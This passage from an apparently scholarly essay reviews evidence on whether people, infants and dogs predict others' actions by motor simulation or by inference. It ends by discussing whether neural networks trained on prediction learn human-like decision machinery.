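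Training experiments can separate the effect of performing an action from the effect of seeing it. In *Throwing in the dark*, novices practised throwing darts at three areas of a board. One group could not see their own movements and learned only where each dart had landed. They became better at predicting throws from interrupted clips, and did as well as a group who could see their movements. People who only watched, or who had no practice at all, did not improve. The group that threw without seeing had gained no visual familiarity with throwing, so their improvement must have come from performing the action.

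People can also learn to predict an action without performing it. *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences* describes people who never practised throwing but learned to associate interrupted clips of throws with landing places. Their predictions improved too, perhaps because the test required the same association they had practised.

In *An Action-Incongruent Secondary Task Modulates Prediction Accuracy in Experienced Performers*, Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2016) tried to interrupt motor simulation. Experienced and novice darts players predicted throws while exerting force with the right arm. The experienced players became less accurate and did no better than novices, both for their own throws and for other people's. Listening for tones or mimicking the throw did not have this effect. According to UBC's *Anticipating with our bodies*,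 a summary from the laboratory that ran these studies, the interference comes from using the throwing arm and not the other hand.

This is better evidence for motor simulation than the self-advantage, because the same people predicted better or worse depending on whether their throwing arm was busy. However, moving an arm also sends signals to the parts of the visual system that perceive arms, so the task may have disturbed the players' vision instead. If it did, it should have disturbed the novices' vision too, but their accuracy did not fall. Their accuracy may already have been too low for the task to reduce it.

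### Players and spectators

Professional athletes share a skill that most spectators lack. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed films of free throws to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. The expert watchers did not play, but saw about as much basketball as the players did. Each film stopped at one of ten points, and viewers had to say whether the ball would go in or answer "I don't know". The third option was included because a player in a real game can wait for more information before reacting. The table gives the average share of each answer.

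| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

When players gave an answer other than "don't know", they were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for novices and about 72% for expert watchers. Years of watching seem to have made the watchers more willing to answer but no more accurate. The players also needed less of the film. Their correct answers outnumbered their "don't know" answers once they had seen 0.57 seconds, when they had only the shooter's movements to go on. Novices reached that point only at 0.78 seconds, when the ball left the shooter's hand.

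The comparison with the watchers shows that seeing a lot of basketball is not enough. But the researchers did not decide who became a player or a journalist. People with a good eye for movement may be more likely to succeed as professionals, so the players may have had that eye before they became skilled. Players also watch opponents in order to react to them, which may teach them more than watching from the stands. The dart-training studies avoid this selection problem because the researchers decided who would practise, but they trained novices briefly and did not produce experts.

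In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues measured activity in the viewers' motor systems by applying a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls hand and arm muscles. The pulse makes those muscles twitch, and the twitch is larger if that part of the brain is already active. The players' twitches were larger when they watched basketball shots than when they watched soccer kicks or saw a still picture of a basketball player. The expert watchers showed the same pattern, although they had been no better than novices at predicting shots. A motor system that responds selectively to basketball is therefore not enough for accurate prediction. Only the players showed extra activation at a particular moment in shots that were going to miss. This suggests that accurate prediction depends on how finely the observer's motor system follows the details of a shot.

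### People born without arms

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants perceived, anticipated, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people. If predicting arm movements required motor simulation, they should have been bad at it.

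People without arms tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, except when the position ahead would be awkward for a human body. People with arms show the same bias, and researchers had taken it as a sign of motor simulation, in which observers predict a movement by drawing on how their own arms move. Since the bias also occurs in people without arms, observers must be able to learn what arms can do by looking at them.

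Eye movements produced a similar dispute. According to Flanagan Lab's *Gaze behaviour during action observation*, people who watch someone stack blocks look where the hand is about to go, just as they do when they stack blocks themselves. When the blocks move without a visible actor, their eyes tend to follow the blocks instead. The laboratory took this as evidence that observers run the same programs as the actor. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza's *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* (2017) reported that predictive gaze can be normal in someone who cannot simulate the observed movements.

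The two researchers later moderated their position. In 2016 they had tested five people on *point-light displays*, which show an actor only as a dozen dots on the main joints. Three were unusually bad at recognising arm actions in this form, but the other two did well, so the researchers concluded that vision alone could cope even with such poor displays. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs.

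In one experiment, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing a guitar, in clips that began at a third of a second and grew longer. The people without arms needed no more of the film than the comparison group to name the action. But when they watched the point-light displays, the seven who lacked only arms recognised a median of 10 of 20 arm actions, while the comparison group recognised 14. Of 20 other actions, such as walking backwards, they recognised 18 and the comparison group 17. The eighth participant, who was born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When the researchers showed the same 20 arm actions as ordinary films, nearly everybody recognised nearly all of them.

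Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people usually recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and that motor simulation helps when the view is too poor or too unfamiliar for a quick match. For example, an observer who copies a puzzling gesture in his own motor system can remember it longer while he works out what it was. On this view, an observer does not need to resemble the target to recognise an easy action, though resemblance improves performance in hard cases.

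The 2023 paper is limited evidence about prediction because its experiments tested whether people could name an action, not whether they could predict what would happen next. One of the eight participants also had normal, working hands attached just below her shoulders, so she could presumably have simulated some finger movements. The statistical test in the earlier studies of individual patients has only about a 60% chance of detecting a large deficit in one person. The result for mimed actions is firmer because it compares whole groups, and the data favoured "no worse than other people" over "worse" by a factor of six.

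A more general difficulty is that people who cannot simulate an action may compensate in other ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if these people perform a task as well as everyone else, simulation is not necessary for the task, but everyone else may still use it. People who grow up without arms may develop an exceptionally efficient visual system, in which case their success would be weak evidence of how others do the task.

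Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply with evidence from people who lost control of their movements as adults. Over three years, disease destroyed much of the brain tissue that controls movement in a patient known as J.R., and he found it harder and harder to perform actions. He still recognised actions as quickly and accurately as other people. J.R. had a normal body for most of his life, so he may have relied on knowledge he had gained by moving. But he did not have a lifetime to develop a substitute for motor simulation, and people born without arms never had the experience of moving them. To explain both cases, a defender of motor simulation would have to appeal to past experience for J.R. and to compensation for people born without arms.

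### Blindness and lost disgust

People blind from birth cannot draw on their own visual experience to imagine seeing. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned the brains of such adults as they considered short passages about other people. The brain regions that respond to passages about beliefs in sighted adults did so in blind adults too, and responded less to passages about bodily sensations. Blind and sighted adults also showed similar activity when a character had learned something by seeing it. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, found that activity in these regions also reflects how a person came to know something, in both blind and sighted adults.

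Similar brain activity does not guarantee equally good predictions, and studies of children suggest that blindness can affect how well people predict others. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave 116 children aged seven to ten tasks in which someone holds a false belief. The 23 who were totally blind did worse than the 60 who could see, and the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, which used verbal tasks, found no delay, though many of its participants were old enough to have caught up. The paper suggests that blind children compensate by relying more on language. If so, blind adults may understand seeing because they have spent decades listening to people talk about what they can and cannot see.

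A simulation theorist can accept all this. Suppose the neighbour is blind, and someone tells him that the gate across the field is locked and that the commuter cannot see it from the fence. He needs to know something about eyesight to work out that she believes the gate is open. He can then feed that belief, as a pretend one, into his own decision machinery, as a sighted neighbour would. Blindness changes how he chooses the pretend inputs, but his decision machinery can still be like hers. The findings therefore count against the idea that a predictor must have had the target's experiences, but they don't settle how he predicts her action from her belief.

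Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that gradually damages the brain, can impair a person's sense of disgust. People with this impairment are also bad at recognising disgust on other people's faces, but they can still recognise it from other visual cues. This is roughly what we would expect if people normally recognise a disgusted face by faintly feeling disgust themselves, and use knowledge about disgusting things to interpret the rest of a scene.

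However, the disease damages several functions at once. The same brain tissue might produce disgust and separately store information about what disgusted faces look like, so damage to it would remove both even if neither depended on the other. The preserved ability is also hard to reconcile with any claim that someone must be able to feel disgust to attribute it.

People born with facial paralysis cannot produce expressions but can presumably have the emotions behind them. According to *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some of them recognise expressions as efficiently as other people. This counts against the view that observers must copy a face with their own facial muscles, or with the brain areas that control them, to recognise its expression, but not against the view that observers recognise an emotion by having a weak version of it.

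### Mirror neurons

In the 1990s, researchers recorded from single brain cells in macaque monkeys and found some, which they called *mirror neurons*, that fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it sees someone else do so. Brain imaging later suggested that people have a similar system in the lower frontal and parietal areas. Many researchers concluded that an observer understands an action when seeing it activates the matching commands in his own motor system, because he knows what he would be doing if he carried them out. They called this *direct matching*. In 1998 Alvin Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese argued that mirror neurons supported the simulation theory of mindreading, because the observer seemed to reuse the brain machinery he acts with.

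A copy of a movement doesn't always reveal its purpose. Suppose a woman turns on a light with her knee. If she is carrying a heavy stack of folders, an observer sees why at once, but if her hands are empty, the same movement is puzzling. In *Investigating Action Understanding*, Brass, Schmitt and colleagues (2007) used cases like this to compare direct matching with goal-based inference. They showed ten unusual actions in three versions each, and analysed the brain activity of 15 viewers. Besides the two versions above, a third showed the woman holding a single light folder that she could easily have moved to one hand. A separate group of 15 people rated how plausible each version was.

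The superior temporal sulcus, an area along the side of the brain, was more active when her hands were free than when they were full, and activity for the single folder fell in between. This area responds to the sight of other people's actions but doesn't have mirror properties. The researchers found no difference in the mirror areas, even at a much more lenient statistical threshold, and none at a specific spot in the frontal mirror area that an earlier study had linked to understanding intentions. They concluded that people make sense of unusual actions mainly by inference, and that mirroring helps only with familiar actions in their usual settings.

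The absence of a difference is compatible with motor simulation of the movement itself, because the knee moved in the same way in all three versions and a system that only copied movements would respond to all of them equally. The result counts against the stronger claim that mirror areas work out *why* someone acts. However, a viewer might still have explained the movement by imagining what would make him use his own knee, and could have done so outside the mirror areas. Imaging shows which areas become more active during a task, but not whether the viewer needs that activity or what kind of process it belongs to. The viewers also had an easier task than prediction, since they only had to notice when a clip stopped early.

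In *Action mirroring and action understanding*, Csibra (2007) argues that the direct-matching account has the order of events backwards. He proposes that the observer first interprets the action by other means, often in terms of its goal, and then uses their own motor system to work out how they would achieve that goal. This also produces motor activity that resembles the target's, but the observer's understanding causes the activity, not the reverse.

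Several findings fit this order better. A monkey's mirror neurons respond when a hand reaches for food behind a screen, but not when the monkey sees the same reach and knows that nothing is there. About 60% of mirror neurons match the observed action only loosely. For example, a cell that is active when the monkey grasps with its hand may also respond when it sees someone grasp with the mouth. In another experiment, monkeys spent two months watching people pick up food with a stick. The monkeys never learned to do this themselves, but some of the neurons that fired when they took food by hand began to fire when they saw the stick used. The monkeys had no command that matched the movement, but they had one that would achieve the same goal.

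Csibra sees a dilemma for direct matching. If mirror neurons copy a movement faithfully, their activity is no evidence that the monkey understands what the movement is for. If they respond to its purpose, as some experiments suggest, their activity must depend on information that a copy of the movement does not contain.

Csibra concludes that the main function of mirroring is to predict how an action will unfold. Many mirror neurons become active hundreds of milliseconds before a hand reaches its target. When people watch someone bend and straighten a wrist at a steady rate, the reflexes of their own wrist muscles rise and fall at the same rate, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of the movement they are watching. An observer with a good guess at the goal can use his own motor system to anticipate the movements that will follow. Csibra thinks this method is most effective when the target belongs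 to the same species and has similar physical limits, so the resemblance requirement also applies to predicting movement.

His proposal explains why basketball players and journalists differ in predicting shots. Both can tell that a man is shooting at the basket, but only the players can use their own practised shot to predict whether the ball will go in. The proposal also implies that people born without arms should recognise actions normally but anticipate arm movements badly, yet Vannuscorps and Caramazza found in 2016 that they anticipated them as efficiently as anyone else. The results may differ partly because predicting a free throw requires more precision. An observer can learn by looking that a hand moving towards a cup is about to pick it up, but a free throw can miss because of a small error in the shooter's movement that even people who watch basketball for a living often fail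 to detect.

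## Infants who predict agents unlike themselves

Adults who have never thrown a dart, or who were born without arms, have still spent decades pursuing goals and watching other people do so, whereas young infants have done little of either. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, note that babies begin to reach for objects and pick them up at about four or five months, and to manipulate them at about six to eight. A three-month-old who tries to pick up a ball usually bats it away. If she expects an adult to reach sensibly round an obstacle, that expectation can't come from her own practised reaching. Researchers can also show infants targets that have no human body, such as a circle on a screen.

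### Measuring what an infant expects

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. An infant first watches one event repeatedly until her interest fades, a stage called *habituation*. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this stage ended when her looking time had halved or after 12 repetitions. She then sees two altered versions of the event in turn, and an experimenter times how long she looks at each. Infants tend to look longer when they notice an important change.

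However, infants may look longer at something just because they haven't seen it before. Gergely and colleagues controlled for this in 1995 by making the sensible action the unfamiliar one. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Infants who had only memorised the movement should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new to them, but the infants in the study looked longer at the jump.

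Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same result for nine-month-olds. He also describes a control experiment in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the circle never needed to jump. Infants who had watched this version gave no sign of thinking that the small circle was trying to reach the other circle. Liu and Spelke (2017) point out that the control result has other possible explanations. They found that six-month-olds expect an agent to take a straight path when nothing is in the way, and the least curved path available when something is.

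Infants can also work out a goal they never see the target reach. In another of Csibra's animations, a big ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the big ball, which cannot fit, goes round them. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it followed the small ball through. In a second test, the small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the big ball rolled past than if it stopped beside the small one. Both results make sense if the infants thought the big ball was trying to catch the small one.

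No command to an infant's muscles would make her move like a circle or a ball, so she can't be predicting them by copying their movements in her own motor system. She could still be attributing desires to them. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, doubt this but say they cannot rule it out. They suggest testing autistic children, who have particular difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If predicting the circle doesn't require this, these children should find it easy.

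### An arm that no one could have

A simulation theorist could reply that infants treat circles as a special case and use their own bodies to predict people. *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions* (Southgate, Johnson and Csibra, 2008) tested infants' responses to a human arm moving in a way that no real arm can. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of six to eight months saw the arm "snaking" round an obstacle to reach an object. They also saw an action that a real person could perform but that was less efficient, in which the person moved other objects aside unnecessarily before reaching. The infants looked longer at the less efficient action.

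An infant's own arm cannot snake around things. If she predicted the reach by running her own motor commands, the impossible movement should have surprised her more. *Infants Visual Recognition of Pincer Grip Emerges Between 9 and 12 Months* notes that infants of this age may not detect what an elbow can and cannot do, or may disregard it, so they may not have considered the movement impossible. This does not help the motor account much, because an infant who simulates the reach does not need to know about elbows if her own motor system already has their limits.

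Brain measurements also suggest that infants can understand actions they cannot perform. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that infants represent the goals of such actions, and concludes that a region of the anterior parietal cortex can represent these goals without a matching motor command.

### What infants learn by acting

The best evidence that infants rely on their own experience comes from a different task, which Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the ball than when it went to the new place and took the bear. They apparently saw the bear as the goal of the reach. Csibra cautions that this shows only that infants associate the hand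 with a particular toy, not that they understand reaching as a means of getting it.

Three-month-olds look equally long at both events. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave infants of this age a few minutes' practice picking up soft toys with "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that the toys cling to them. Afterwards, these infants looked longer when an actor reached for a different toy, as six-month-olds do, while infants without the practice did not. A simulation theorist would expect this result if infants understand other people's reaches by drawing on their own.

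Older infants also seem to learn from using tools. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, taught 80 nine-month-olds to pull in a toy with a cane. Training took about three and a half minutes on average, and half the infants trained before a test of understanding and half after it. In the test, an experimenter hooked the cane round one of two toys without moving the toy, then let the infant choose one. Infants who had already trained chose the hooked toy 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, who did no better than chance. Because this test measures choices, it avoids some of the doubts about looking time.

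Parents filled in a questionnaire about their infants' problem-solving skills, and the infants with weaker skills gained most from the training. Among infants who took the test first, those with better problem-solving skills chose the experimenter's toy more often (a correlation of 0.36). General motor development did not predict their choices, so the link seems to be with a particular kind of skill rather than with maturity.

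It is less clear that the trained infants succeeded by simulating the experimenter. Those who had learned to use the cane well understood her action no better than those who had learned badly, although earlier studies had linked skill to understanding. The experimenter had also handed over the toy after every training trial, even when the infant failed to retrieve it, so an infant who never mastered the cane could still have learned that people use canes to get toys. Chung and colleagues consider this explanation, and also the possibility that infants saw the training as a joint activity with the experimenter. Their study had no group that only watched. An earlier cane study did, and the infants who practised came to understand the action better than those who watched, which is harder to explain unless acting plays some special role.

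### Infants who have never reached for anything

Liu and colleagues think the sticky-mittens results fit poorly with the idea that infants learn what a goal is from their own actions. Trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys that they used. If they had learned a general idea of goals, they should be able to apply it more widely. Yet after training, infants also expect a person who has been reaching over a barrier to reach straight for the toy once the barrier is gone. The training included no barriers, so they must have understood something about efficient action before it.

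Liu and colleagues suggest that the mittens simplify what happens when someone picks something up. An infant can't see the weight of a ball or the force of a grip, so she may not understand how a hand lifts it. With Velcro, the toy moves as soon as the mitten touches it. If this is why the training helps, making the effect of an action obvious should help untrained infants too.

None of the 152 three-month-olds tested had used the mittens. The infants watched a woman reach over a barrier for a ball. The barrier then disappeared, and she reached for the ball either directly or in the same curve as before, which was now unnecessary. When she had picked up the ball with a gloved hand, infants looked at the curved and direct reaches for about the same time (18.0 and 16.8 seconds on average). When her gloved fingers touched the ball and it lit up, they looked longer at the curved reach (15.4 seconds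 compared with 12.4). This preference disappeared when her fingers stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. It also disappeared, and slightly reversed, when the barrier had stood behind the ball, out of her way.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with 52 new infants and got the same pattern. When the woman touched the ball, infants looked at the curved reach for 12.2 seconds and the direct one for 7.8. When she stopped short, they looked at the curved reach for 11.4 seconds and the direct one for 12.9. Infants therefore do not need to have reached successfully themselves to form this kind of expectation. But three-month-olds have already had time to watch other people, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether they learn about action in that time or are born with some understanding of it. They also allow that the infants may not have expected efficiency,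 but only noticed that something relevant to the woman's path had gone.

Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, returned to Woodward's task. They suspected that three-month-olds had failed it because the evidence was ambiguous. A person who always reaches for a bear on the left may want the bear or want to touch whatever is on the left. Older infants assume she wants the bear, but younger ones may have no reason to favour either explanation.

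Woo and colleagues therefore varied the evidence in five experiments, with 20 three-month-olds in the first and 24 in each of the others. They report 117 participants, but 21 infants took part in both of the last two experiments, so there were fewer than 100 different infants. In every experiment, the objects changed colour when the actor touched one of them. The table shows infants' average looking time for each test event.

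| What infants saw first | Actor goes to a different object | Actor goes to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects, then tested with new arm movements | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| Hand falls on one object in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

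Infants expected the actor to keep going to the same object if he had followed it from place to place, and to the same place if he had kept going there whatever object was in it. In the fourth experiment he changed seats before the test, so both test events involved unfamiliar movements, but infants still expected him to go to the same place. In the last experiment, his arm dropped so that the back of his hand landed on the object while he looked away, and infants formed no expectation. They had evidently learned more than which object changed colour when a hand touched it. But the actor's gaze, arm movement and hand position all differed from the earlier experiments, so nobody knows which of these mattered.

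### How experience could change expectations

Woo and colleagues propose that infants understand early on that actions have goals, and learn from experience which goals are likely. Inverse planning can express this proposal. In an illustration with invented numbers, an infant considers only two possible goals, the bear and the place on the left, and assumes that an actor does what his goal requires 90% of the time.

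In Woodward's task, the bear is always on the left at first, so each reach for it has a probability of 0.9 whether the goal is the bear or the left side. The infant therefore can't learn from the reaches which goal is right. If she began by thinking the two goals equally likely, she still does after ten reaches, and looks equally long at both test events. If an older infant began with a probability of 0.9 that people reach for objects, that probability is also unchanged, and she is surprised when the hand takes the ball.

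Now suppose the bear moves to the middle and the actor reaches for it there. This reach has a probability of 0.9 if he wants the bear, but only 0.1 if he wants the place on the left. For the infant who thought the goals equally likely, the probability that he wants the bear rises to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. A second such reach raises it to about 0.99. So one or two informative reaches can have the same effect as months of experience.

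On this account, practice with sticky mittens raises the probability an infant assigns to object goals before she sees anyone else act, but does not change how she reasons. The account also explains why trained infants expect direct reaches when a barrier disappears. Once they think the person wants the toy, they use the rationality principle to predict how she will get it. The account is consistent with the training's narrow effect too, because an infant who has used one pair of mittens may have learned only what people want when they wear such mittens.

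A simulation theorist could explain the same change by saying that the training makes the infant want toys, and that she then attributes this desire to other people. But nobody had taught Woo and colleagues' infants to want whatever was in a certain place, and they attributed that goal as readily as the other. Woo and colleagues also ask how an infant could learn about goals from her own actions. If she experiences only light, sound and movement when she acts, she still has to work out that her movements have a goal.

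The account does not by itself explain why infants learned more from practising with a cane than from watching someone else use it. If experience only provides evidence about likely goals, watching should help too. The infants in Woo and colleagues' study did learn by watching, but only about one actor in one session. It is unknown whether they would then expect the next person they met to reach for objects.

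### Dogs that watch people

Pet dogs spend years watching people do things dogs cannot, and unlike infants, they have finished developing. In *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 13 dogs as they watched videos based on Woodward's task. A hand or a mechanical claw took one of two toys three times, the toys swapped places, and the video stopped before the next grasp. The dogs did not look first at the toy the hand had taken before. They tended to look at whichever toy was higher on the screen.

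In a second experiment, 19 dogs, including 11 from the first, watched a person or a self-moving box approach a toy and kick or bump it. Again, their first looks showed no clear expectation. But their pupils were larger when the person or box took a new path to the old toy than when it took the old path to a new toy. Larger pupils can signal surprise, so the dogs may have expected the same path rather than the same goal.

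One would expect these results if understanding an action requires being able to perform it, but also if the dogs found the evidence ambiguous, as the infants did in Woo and colleagues' first experiment. The study was also too small to be conclusive. Lonardo and colleagues calculated that it would probably have missed even a large effect on where dogs looked first, and most dogs made no anticipatory look towards either toy on a given trial.

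Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, found the opposite with 80 dogs and live actors. Each dog watched either a woman or a small wheeled or rolling robot approach the same one of two objects about ten times. The objects then swapped places. When the actor set off again, dogs looked longer at the old object, both before the actor turned towards either object and when it went to the other one. The dogs expected the robots to approach the old object as much as they expected the woman to.

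Robots resemble dogs even less than people do, so this counts against the idea that dogs predict only targets that move as they do. However, some dogs had first seen the robot move in a way that gave no sign it was moving by itself, and they reacted in the same way as the rest. The researchers suggest that these dogs changed their minds when they later saw the robot start and turn on its own. A simpler explanation is that the dogs had learned to associate the actor with the object it kept visiting. The experiment did not test whether they expected the actor to take an efficient route. The actors also only walked or rolled up to an object, and dogs walk up to objects all the time.

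### How reliable the looking-time evidence is

Looking time is an indirect measure of prediction. An infant who looks longer at a pointless jump may realise only afterwards that it made no sense, without having predicted a straight path. Studies of where infants look *before* an action finishes test prediction more directly, but their results are mixed. Lonardo and colleagues cite one in which infants looked ahead to the old toy in its new place, and a later replication across several laboratories in which infants anticipated the old path instead. They also cite a 2022 paper in which Markus Paulus argues against relying on looking-time studies of this kind at all.

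The samples are small and infants vary greatly. In Woo and colleagues' second experiment, infants looked for an average of 13.2 seconds at the reach for a different object, with a standard deviation of 16.2 seconds. Comparing each infant with herself removes some of this variation, but a few infants can still strongly affect the results. Liu and colleagues left such infants out of their main analysis and reported the results with them included in a supplement. Woo and colleagues registered their analysis plans in advance, as did Liu and colleagues for all but their first three experiments. Registering a plan makes it less likely that researchers chose an analysis because it gave the desired result.

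Imitation studies provide evidence that does not depend on looking time. Csibra describes a study in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. The infants could have switched it on more easily with their hands, but most of them later copied her if her hands had been free. Only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders. They apparently understood that she had used her head because her hands were busy. A simulation theorist can explain this equally well, because an infant whose hands were full might also use their head.

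### Simulation without a matching body

Infants might simulate a target's plan without simulating its movements. A three-month-old cannot reach round a barrier, but she may want things and may already have some ability to find a short path between two places. She could predict the path of a hand or a circle by applying this ability to the pretend goal of getting to the bear. This would count as simulation if she also used the ability to guide her own movements, or was going to.

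The experiments cannot rule out that infants predict the circle's path by simulation, because the shortest path is also the one an infant's own planning would favour. But the infant and the circle need to resemble each other only slightly, in that both take the shortest available path to their goals. Any efficient agent meets that condition, so at this level simulation requires no more of the target than the rationality principle does. The simulation matches what the target computes, and Fisher thought such an abstract match too weak to make simulation a distinctive theory.

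As with the observer who had a bad knee, the two accounts lead to different predictions when predictor and target find different routes easy. Adult dogs may suit such a test better than infants because they have long experience of what is easy for them. A dog could watch a wheeled robot fail to climb a step and then use a longer ramp. Experimenters could then move the goal so that the robot again had to choose between a step and a ramp. A dog that simulated the robot's choice with its own body should expect the robot to take the step and look there, whereas a dog that reasoned from the robot's goal and abilities should look towards the ramp.

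## Whether prediction training produces human-like machinery

People, dogs and infants who predict by simulation use abilities they already have, but a neural network starts with none. Before training, its adjustable numbers are random, and it predicts the next word no better than chance.

Gordon argues that simulation needs fewer resources than a theory. This is a good point about people, who already have decision machinery before they predict anyone and can use it off-line with few extra resources. An untrained network makes no choices, so it has no decision machinery to use off-line. If it ends up with human-like decision machinery, it must have learned that machinery because doing so improved its predictions.

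A learned predictor can be accurate without resembling its target. Herschbach discusses a standard account of movement control in which, when someone reaches for a cup, part of the brain receives a copy of the command to the arm and predicts what the eyes will see before the real signal arrives. Its predictions have to match the arm's movements, but nothing in it resembles an arm. Herschbach therefore groups it with programs that describe their targets, such as weather models, rather than with working replicas. A network could likewise predict commuters without resembling them.

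### What a network could learn

Suppose a network is given a description of the commuter at the fence and must estimate the probability that she crosses the field. It might have learned a copy of the human decision process. If so, parts of the network would represent her dislike of wet shoes and her wish to catch the train, and the network would weigh the two as she does and reproduce any tendency to panic.

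It might instead have learned a tacit theory, for example that people who are late take shortcuts and that people in office clothes avoid mud. Or it might have learned a general planner, which finds good routes for any agent, together with estimates of this woman's goals and biases. This would be a learned form of inverse planning, and the same planner could also predict a delivery robot's route.

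These options overlap, since a planner with enough corrections for people's limits would work much as people do. A network could also learn a messy mix of them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that networks often learn "fractured" representations, which use separate mechanisms in different contexts where a single mechanism could work in all of them. Such a network might predict people's attachment to mugs with one mechanism and to lottery tickets with another.

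### Why training might favour a copy

Human decisions produce the records that a network learns from. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes behind it. A network that reproduced those processes would respond to everything that people respond to.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good predictions require part of this machinery. The proof treats each prediction as a bet between two outcomes and measures *regret*, the share of the best achievable success rate that an agent loses. Suppose commuters with fifteen minutes to spare cross the field 90% of the time, and commuters with twenty-five minutes cross it 10% of the time. A network that always makes the better bet wins 90% of its bets. A network whose internal state is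 the same in both cases must make the same bet in both, so it wins only 50% when averaged over the two cases, and its regret is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. A network with low regret must therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of commuter.

The theorem does not require a network to make distinctions that its tasks never test. It also does not specify how the network turns a distinction into a prediction. For example, a table with separate rows for fifteen and twenty-five minutes would also distinguish the commuters.

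A copy of the human process should also hold up better in unfamiliar situations. If a swarm of bees blocks the path, a table of past closures has no entry for it, but a copy that includes human fear can still produce a choice. Training doesn't directly reward success on cases outside the training data, but the text is so varied that most passages are new to the network when it predicts them. A mechanism that works only on passages the network has already seen therefore does little to improve its predictions. This favours general mechanisms over memorised ones, but a good theory or a planner is also general, so a copy has an advantage over them only if the human process is easier to learn than a good summary of its effects.

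### Whether networks converge

A more ambitious argument is that all capable networks, and brains too, end up encoding the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared networks' *representations*, the lists of numbers that encode their inputs. For each item, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models on pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia.

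Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also cite evidence that networks' representations match activity in the brain, perhaps because both face similar tasks. But they note that agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers also often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence too.

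Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance, partly because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled which items were matched between networks and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared.

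*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used 1,024 image-caption pairs, so two items could be neighbours just because nothing closer was available. When the search covered 15 million pairs, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. For example, when the data includes many cars, a car's nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, did not fall in this way.

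Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of this dispute to tests of different strength. Two networks can place the same items near each other but at different distances. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger's correction can remove the trend because of how it handles the search for the best layers. An item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke's group found. Shi and colleagues conclude that whether networks converge in their overall arrangement of items remains an open question.

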